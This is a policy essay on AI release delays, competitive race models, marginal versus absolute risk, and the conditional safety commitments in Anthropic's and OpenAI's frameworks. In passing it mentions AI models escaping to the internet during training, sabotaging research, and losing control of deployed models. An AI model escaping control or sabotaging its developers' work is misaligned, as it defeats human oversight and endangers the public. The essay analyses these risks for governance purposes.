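An anonymous hotline would not have helped with this OpenAI update, since the testers had already told the people in charge. But the testers could only advise, and they had no numbers to support their impression, as others at the meeting did. An experienced tester's unease is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on test scores. A company could give it more weight by requiring a few days' further investigation whenever several testers independently raise the same concern. That rule would have delayed the update by a few days, roughly as long as the faulty version was available.

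### Whether insiders can be relied on

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". On this view, the details of committees and channels matter little, because executives appoint the advisers, employees hold shares whose value depends on the next model, and anyone who blocks a launch has to go on working with the people whose bonuses and plans suffered. OpenAI's staff did side with Altman against the board after it dismissed him.

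In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable, because the companies know far more about their systems' risks than they have to disclose. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee.

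Both sides are right about different decisions. When a model escaped to the internet during training in September 2026, only people inside OpenAI could have stopped the run within minutes, and no outside regulator would have known in time. But a company prepares a release over weeks, so it has time to involve people who gain nothing from the launch and little excuse for leaving them out.

The people with the least to gain from a release also tend to know the least about it. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but they depend on the company's briefings. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. More independence will not fix this unless independent overseers get evidence from working staff before a decision is made.

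One modest remedy would be to let Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or any ten of the employees who see the unredacted Risk Report, postpone a release for two weeks. Only the board could lift the hold early, so the directors would hear the objection while it could still make a difference. Somebody would occasionally use this power badly, but that would delay the release by two weeks at most. How much the delay hurt the company would depend largely on what its competitors did in the meantime.

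## Why competition makes delay expensive

Even a developer without competitors would lose money by holding a model back, so at some point it would have to stop testing and release the model. Waiting another week makes sense as long as the tests avert more expected harm than the delay costs, and competitors increase that cost.

### How long one developer should wait

Suppose a finished model has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would do $50 billion of harm after release, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the fault exists, testing for t weeks catches it with probability 1 − e^(−t/4), which is 22% after one week, 63% after four and 86% after eight. A fault caught before release does no harm. Each week of delay costs the company $100 million. All these numbers are illustrative.

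Waiting t weeks averts $1 billion × (1 − e^(−t/4)) of expected harm. The averted harm grows by $250 million a week at first, but more slowly as the tests find less. After 4 × ln(2.5), or about 3.7 weeks, the growth falls to $100 million a week, which is the weekly cost of delay, so waiting longer costs more than it saves.

This assumes that the company pays for all the harm. If it bears only a tenth, waiting saves it at most $25 million a week and costs it $100 million, so it releases at once. It would wait only if it bore more than 40% of the harm. Companies often bear much less than all of it, because a bankrupt company can't pay and the law may limit what a company owes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American nuclear operators, whose liability Congress capped in 1957 at the most insurance the industry could get.

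Now suppose the company again pays for all the harm, but competitors take some of its customers while it waits, which doubles the cost of waiting to $200 million a week. The best wait falls to about 0.9 weeks.

| Situation | Best wait for the company | Chance of catching the fault | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm, delay costs $100m a week | 3.7 weeks | 60% | $400m |
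| Bears all the harm, competitors double the cost | 0.9 weeks | 20% | $800m |
| Bears a tenth of the harm, delay costs $100m a week | None | 0% | $1bn |

Most of the extra $100 million a week is revenue that moves to a competitor, so the company loses it but society doesn't. If the original $100 million was a fair measure of society's loss, the best wait for society is still 3.7 weeks. The company's cost would fall back towards $100 million a week if its competitors waited as long as it did.

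The best wait depends just as much on the estimated probability of a fault. If the estimate is 1% instead of 2%, the best wait is again 0.9 weeks, and at 4% it is 6.4 weeks. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic fault to within a factor of two, so a company that wants to release can easily choose an estimate that justifies releasing.

A cost of $100 million a week is plausible. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German guide for investors. A loss of $100 million would be about 8% of that weekly revenue. A company would normally lose only a fraction of its revenue during a delay because it keeps selling its existing models.

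### A model of the race

The example assumes a fixed loss from competition, but competitors respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

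Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than another team winning. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so s is lower with more teams or more enmity. If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety.

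The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know every team's capability. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a race with μ = 2, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as increasing its capability by half the full range.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all of them |
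|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here, as expected. More surprisingly, so does knowing the teams' capabilities. Teams that don't know their own or anyone else's capability all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a team that knows everyone's capability can see how much caution it must give up to compete.

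For example, suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, at full enmity. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping just below 0.2, and it would prefer a roughly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team would have to abandon all precautions to win, which would gain it nothing. The size of its lead therefore limits how careful the leader can be. In general, its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity level e, up to a maximum of 1.

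However, more teams can make the race safer when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When capability and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

The information in this model is about capability, so the result is a reason to worry about leaderboards and leaked training plans, but not a reason against publishing a Risk Report or letting outsiders check safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree on anything.

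### Which assumptions drive the results

The model assumes that there is a single prize and that only the winner's precautions matter. But AI companies have sold competing models side by side for years, and the company in second place still earns money. If it loses a few weeks, it loses some sales, which is closer to the $200 million example than to losing everything. The winner-take-all assumption fits better, and the paper's more pessimistic results become more relevant, if recursive self-improvement lets the leading company use its models to build their successors faster than anyone else can.

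*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race with many rounds. Teams that skip precautions move faster but risk setbacks and penalties, and teams imitate successful strategies. If a team can achieve supremacy soon, those that ignore safety win, at a cost to society. If supremacy is far off, this happens only under some conditions, and under others society would gain if teams took more risks. Pressure to cut corners should therefore grow as companies come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that supremacy is near.

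In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down. A reader on LessWrong objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. For example, an unsafe agent that deletes its users' files is also hard to sell.

Suppose we change the formula so that a share k of safety work improves the product enough to make up for the time it takes, and only the remaining 1 − k slows the team down. In the case without information, the equilibrium becomes s = μ/(en(1 − k)). With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is 60% if k = 0, 20% if k = 0.5, and zero if k = 0.6. But k is probably low for the precautions discussed here, such as waiting three more weeks in case a rare fault turns up.

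### How briefly any model leads

In the model, a leader's caution depends on its lead, and leads have become short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time on top has been about seven weeks.

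These counts are by model, so some leads may have ended because a company released its own successor. Also, not all customers switch whenever an index changes. Still, a company that spends three extra weeks on tests gives up almost half of the typical time at the top.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

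A six-week delay by one American company could therefore erase a typical lead over its domestic competitors. The same delay by all the American companies together would use up about a third of the smallest gap with China that Epoch has measured. If the American companies delay together, competition with China is a much weaker reason to avoid a short delay than competition within the United States.

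### Shorter tests and late documents

The best-known sign that this pressure affects assessment is the *Financial Times* report of April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relays concerns that the company was racing ahead without proper safeguards. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some OpenAI researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping with biological weapons.

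When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, published that month. Neither this answer nor the company's point about automation includes the number of hours skilled people spent on each model, which an outsider would need.

The comparison also exaggerates the change somewhat, because GPT-4 was a new generation and many later models were smaller steps that could reuse earlier tests. But automation and familiarity do not explain well why testers complained that they had too little time. The reports rest mostly on anonymous sources, who knew the deadline but had to infer the motive because they probably did not see the discussion that set it.

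Safety documents have also come out after the models they describe. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in early February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and took about as long to publish a model card, its version of a system card. Google explained that it considered the first release experimental.

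A company that publishes its risk assessment late may have finished the tests before launch and written up the results afterwards. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests were complete when the model launched, and by the time they can read the document, the model may be halfway through its time as the leading one.

### Drug approvals near a deadline

AI's history is too short to show whether hurried assessments lead to more harm, but drug regulation has a longer record. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications by a deadline, which later became ten months. In March 2008, a study by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with all others. They counted a drug as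 having a severe safety problem if it later received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind, or left the market.

The first version of the study found such problems in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the rest. The FDA found mistakes, and Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. When Carpenter extended the data through 2007, the figures rose to 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The ratio between the two groups fell from almost five in the first version to about two in the extended data.

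The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, but it would no longer be statistically significant if three of the 13 belonged in the other group. The result therefore depends heavily on accurate data, and the FDA said it found no significant difference in its own records.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticised a follow-up study that Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012, arguing that it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected for both. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already answered the first study for the agency, so neither side was neutral. A later literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical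 trial evidence*, still cites Carpenter's finding, but only as suggesting a potential link.

The most likely confounder is difficulty. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with ambiguous evidence, and those drugs might cause more problems whatever the deadline. Frontier models could show the same pattern, since a model with worrying results takes longer to assess, which pushes the end of the assessment closer to the launch date. The study is best read as weak evidence that deadlines make reviews worse. Its reviewers had no stake in the product, though, whereas AI companies assess models that they hope to sell.

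### The case against delay

Opponents of delay often start with the benefits people miss while they wait. Amodei, who thinks the industry should slow down somewhat but not stop, expects enormous benefits for medicine, science and poverty reduction. If advanced AI eventually prevented a million deaths a year, a one-week delay would mean about 19,000 more deaths. Nobody will ever identify those people, so a company or regulator that causes the delay is unlikely to be blamed, while a company that releases a dangerous model certainly will be. On this view, the usual incentives favour too much caution.

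This objection also affects the calculation for a single developer. A company captures only part of its product's value to customers, so it undercounts the benefits of release as well as the harms. Suppose that in the earlier example each week of delay also costs users a further $100 million in value that the company would never have earned. The best wait for society then falls from 3.7 weeks to 0.9, the same drop the company saw when competitors doubled its cost of delay.

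However, the figure of 19,000 lives assumes that holding back one model for a week delays every later cure by a week. It usually would not, because researchers can keep using existing models and new drugs spend years in clinical trials. A serious accident could also delay the benefits for much longer than the tests that would have prevented it. The objection to delay is stronger against long, general pauses than against a few extra weeks of tests.

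Some faults appear only in real use, so a developer can also delay a release and still not find them. If tests could reveal only half of all serious faults, however long they lasted, the best wait in the example would again be 0.9 weeks. Releasing the model in small steps partly avoids this problem, but it also delays access for everyone not included in the first step.

The most influential argument inside the companies is that if a careful developer waits, a less careful one gets ahead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with a hypothetical company that believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. Governments make a similar argument about countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered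 the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, President Trump refused and said "whoever wins AI wins".

The commenter's numbers make a good case against stopping for good, but a short delay is different. Suppose your company has an even chance of finishing first, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. A delay raises your own chance of success from 80% to 85% but makes you somewhat less likely to finish first. It still improves the overall outcome unless it reduces your chance of finishing first by more than ten percentage points. Whether six weeks would do that depends on how close the race is and how near the end. (The 85% is an assumption too, and a delay that the company used badly would improve nothing.)

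The argument also depends on each company's opinion of itself. If two companies each think they have an 80% chance of success and the other has 60%, both will hurry, though at least one is wrong. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this mutual distrust has much the same effect as enmity, because each team places a low value on the other's victory.

Amodei cites China as a reason not to pause, arguing that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that if this were the only worry, there would be ways to manage it. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If not, Amodei's other reasons have to justify going ahead. These are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation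 for that belief.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that competition can make companies more careful. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives "a race to the bottom", but says Anthropic can counteract it by starting a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt and detailed risk analyses that improve public oversight. According to Amodei, its responsible practices also attract the best staff, which pushes other companies to match those practices.

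His main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a specific responsible practice. He asks each of these people to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

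This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and some of them care a great deal about safety. But the claim comes from someone who benefits from it and gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practices it is proud of, so competitors may get a false impression of what recruits want. Acting on that impression would still make competitors safer, but only until they noticed it was false.

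Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frontier safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, although governments were also asking for them. A clearer case came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. According to Mowshowitz, however, neither company has given the evaluators all the access it promised, partly because this is expensive and exposes trade secrets.

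There is less evidence on whether customers reward caution. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, but capable models would explain this at least as well as a reputation for caution. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation brings a competitive advantage, and cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. AI customers have good reason to pay for a model that won't leak their data, but much less reason to pay for one that is unlikely to help a stranger build a weapon, because they would bear almost none of that harm themselves.

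Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on 30 November 2026, when the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The rise added about $190 billion to its value. Investors may have been rewarding caution, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news. But 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report, notes that Alphabet rose 7.4% the same day and that bargain hunters were probably buying Anthropic after its shares had fallen below their offer price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists three more possible causes: news about Anthropic's work on encryption, rumours of strong November sales, and the company's addition to global share indices.

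In any case, one could hardly have measured the cost of the delay from the share price. Even if Anthropic had lost all its revenue for six weeks, at the third-quarter rate, the loss would have been about $8 billion, or 0.6% of the company's value the day before. That would be too small to detect in a daily movement of 16%. The share price shows at most that investors did not panic, which may make it easier for the next chief executive to propose a delay.

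Amodei says a company can do more to raise others' standards when it is in the lead, but he concedes that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks they don't justify a faster race, especially since Amodei says a company can still influence others from second place.

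In the modified race model, Amodei's strategy raises k, the share of safety work that is in a company's own interest, by using that work to attract recruits and improve the company's reputation. It should work best for practices that job candidates can name and competitors can adopt without delaying a launch. Extra weeks of testing are harder to advertise because outsiders seldom know when a company could have released a model. Competitors who match the extra testing lose as many weeks of sales.

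## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that expects to fall behind during a delay can promise caution on the condition that its competitors are careful too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written such conditions into their frontier safety frameworks. Their reasoning relies on the difference between absolute and marginal risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from a set of models, such as one company's or the entire industry's. A company's marginal risk is how much the industry's absolute risk would fall if that company withdrew its models and other companies continued as before.

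Suppose a terrorist group needs a model's help to build a weapon and tries the models of five companies. Each model's safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. The group then has a 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, chance of getting help. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would still be 94%, so that company's marginal risk is only 3 percentage points. Each of the five companies can truthfully say the same. Their marginal risks add up to about 16 points, so no company accounts for the other 81 of the 97 points.

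| Case with five companies | Total risk | Reduction if one withdraws | Reduction if all withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's safeguards have a separate 50% chance of failing | 97% | 3 points | 97 points |
| One jailbreak has a 50% chance of working, on all five models or none | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |
| Each company has a separate 2% chance of losing control of its own model | 9.6% | 1.8 points | 9.6 points |

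If the same jailbreak works on every model, each company can even claim to add no risk. But the risk that a company loses control of its own model comes on top of the same risk from its competitors, so each company adds nearly the full 2%. Low marginal risk is therefore a reasonable defence for a model that might help a criminal who could get the same help elsewhere, but a poor one for a model that might escape or sabotage research.

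In the first case, the first company to release a model adds 50 points and the fifth adds 3, so the argument is most useful to companies that release after others.

Anthropic says marginal risk analysis accounts for the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. In the example, no single company can avoid the risk from the other four, but all five could avoid the entire risk by acting together.

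### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under that promise, if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had, Anthropic could first use faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures would work, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harshest steps.

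Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the think tank GovAI, that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because lowering them would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

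The written commitment was conditional, but many people understood it as a firm promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He had joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the company plan. At higher thresholds, the old policy would also have required security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. The new version makes that security a recommendation for the industry instead.

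Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now begins with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead. When nobody knows much about the competitors, the looser requirements therefore stay in place.

### What Appendix A requires

Anthropic lists three conditional commitments in Appendix A of the policy. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

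| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
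| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic cites as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, but says it would "strongly consider" it. As of July 2026, the company said the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

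The commitment to delay when in the lead became relevant in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold. But the commitment lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed five months to make its model safe, it would be free to stop waiting after three months at most, before finishing that work.

The commitment to match careful competitors is also fragile because a single careless one cancels it. Suppose there are four relevant competitors and each has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four can is only 41%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they can.

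If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is low, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role", a term the policy does not define. Because they approve the report rather than the model, and reports come out three to six months apart, a model could be in use before the trustees vote on the argument for it.

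### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires models with High capabilities to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but it allows an exception. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase. AiNews also reports that OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the industry norm. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risk had changed before making any adjustment, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

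OpenAI's approach resembles Anthropic's old exception more than Anthropic's new policy, since OpenAI starts from its full requirements and needs a reason to lower them. Its promise to acknowledge publicly that it has lowered them is valuable because it lets others dispute the reason.

A promise to keep safeguards above the industry norm is weaker if several companies make it. Suppose five companies rate their safeguards from 0 to 100. Four are at 90 and one is at 50, so the average is 82. The four could drop to 83 and still be above that average. The average would then be about 76, which would let them drop to 77. If they kept going, they would end up at 55, just above the least careful company. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if the company measures each change against the original level of risk, because a series of changes that each seem negligible could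 add up to a large one.

Outsiders also need to know the original requirement to judge an adjustment to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the framework came out in 2025, criticizes OpenAI for not yet specifying how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Nobody could therefore have judged how much an adjustment weakened the requirements at that level.

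OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how it complies with new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The company has been rewriting that framework since August, and could use the rewrite to specify how it would measure overall risk before using the exception.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development. It adds that a careful developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which leaves the world less safe. Anthropic therefore thinks it would be a mistake to promise a pause regardless of what others do.

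Few people dispute that the overall risk depends on every developer, and Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. But some of the risk depends mainly on one company. If Anthropic's model sabotages the company's research, a competitor's bad behaviour does not reduce the harm. Rivals' behaviour is therefore a better excuse for weak filters against misuse, when equally capable models have no filters, than for weak controls on internal deployment.

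Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They wrote this in early 2026. Amodei has since called for legally required assessments, which partly answers their criticism.

The effect of a lone pause on competitors is more controversial. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer mutual restraint but each player gains by breaking it. If some competitors do not want mutual restraint, a promise to join them in it achieves nothing.

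Williams and Freund reply that a pause would credibly signal that Anthropic considers the risks serious, and might prompt others to solve the collective problem. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince anyone that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in such a period would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

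This was a strong argument in February 2026, but it depends on the political mood, which he acknowledges could change. He also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back later that year, though for weeks rather than the years he thought the strictest security might require. A short pause now makes a company look less odd than it might have in February.

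The claim that a careful developer at the frontier makes the world safer is weaker if rivals can steal its models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues in a comment on Karnofsky's post that China could steal the weights of a very powerful model. If he is right, a careful company that builds the best model may also be supplying it to a careless one. Habryka says people who wanted America to stay ahead often told him that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic could not have done so within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its business almost as severely. Anthropic no longer promises this level of security, although the argument for staying at the frontier depends on it.

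Another commenter says Anthropic has greatly reduced the number of safety researchers available elsewhere. If so, some of its safety research might have happened without the company, though researchers at a frontier company can study models that outsiders cannot.

### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Karnofsky also thinks the old promise damaged Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause at great cost. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of those thresholds, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer obliges the company to pause.

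He may be right, but outside assessors could relieve the same pressure without removing the consequence of a finding. A finding that changes nothing is easy to publish, but readers can easily ignore it. Williams and Freund note that acknowledging unacceptable risk in a report while defending deployment would cause less alarm than actually pausing.

Karnofsky also complains that impossible goals motivate people badly. Staff had worked urgently towards the protections of 2025, which they could achieve, but the next level was so far out of reach that they could only gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements. He compares this to a race, in which a runner aiming for a personal record will do better than one aiming for a world record. This is a good reason to set realistic goals for the security team, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the old policy tied the hardest goals to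 dangerous capabilities, which remain dangerous even if the goals are unrealistic.

Williams and Freund see three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They think this last option makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it, partly because they never thought the company was likely to pause.

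They would still have liked more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or a board vote before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. Neither would slow Anthropic down much in a race, so the collective-action argument is a weak reason to refuse them.

Habryka thinks the main damage is to trust. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He compares the change to a website promising never to share private messages, then revising its privacy policy a week later and sharing them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Habryka had quoted, replied that he had only described what the policy required at the time. Karnofsky adds that the revision took about a year of effort, so Anthropic cannot change its policy whenever it likes. Even so, the promise lapsed before the company reached the thresholds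 that would have made it most burdensome.

### Two companies that wait for each other

Conditional commitments can also fail when every company keeps them. Suppose two companies each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence that the other is. If both start by deploying fast, neither sees that evidence, and both can keep doing so without breaking their promises.

Suppose a careful company gets 3 if its rival is also careful and 0 if its rival is fast, while a fast company gets 2 either way. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival has more than a two-thirds chance of being careful. It is stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast, so the result depends on where they start. If both started careful and could relax only on evidence that the other was fast, they would stay careful. Anthropic's old policy worked this way, and that rule is the main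 thing lost in the revision.

The starting point helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma. If being fast against a careful competitor is worth 4, each company gains by being fast whatever the other does, and only an enforceable rule will keep both careful. OpenAI's November proposal for shared thresholds is meant to do this, so that careful companies don't lose out commercially.

In the first situation, either company can break the deadlock with a dated offer, such as a promise to adopt a specific safeguard in March if the other does too. Altman's decision to match Anthropic's offer on embedded evaluators suggests this can work for steps others can see. Appendix A contains no such offer. Karnofsky describes its commitments as a signal of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

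### A lead that nobody can measure

Anthropic must delay as the leader only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how capable competitors' models are, especially those still in training or in internal use. Public rankings do not include these models. If Anthropic's best public model were three months ahead, and a competitor used its models internally for up to four months before release, Anthropic could really be anywhere from three months ahead to one month behind.

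The commitment requires clear evidence of a lead, so Anthropic might be ahead but have no obligation to wait because the evidence is unclear. Its staff would also have a commercial reason to take rumours about a competitor's secret model seriously. If Anthropic instead had to delay unless it had evidence of a close competitor, mistakes about its lead would be less dangerous but more expensive. Karnofsky opposes rules of this kind because they could force a costly pause that nobody thinks is a good idea. Capping the delay at, say, six weeks would limit that cost.

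### A competitor that claims safeguards it lacks

A competitor could also exaggerate its safeguards. If Anthropic believed the claim, it might delay its own model to match protections that did not exist. The delay could still make Anthropic's model safer, but it would give the competitor extra time. If Anthropic distrusted all such claims, honest competitors could never trigger the commitment. A company may also believe its own false claim, as Anthropic presumably did during the 11 months when its bioweapon filters were missing from contractors' conversations.

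By contrast, OpenAI's clause gives a company that wants to relax its own safeguards an incentive to believe that a competitor's are weaker than they are.

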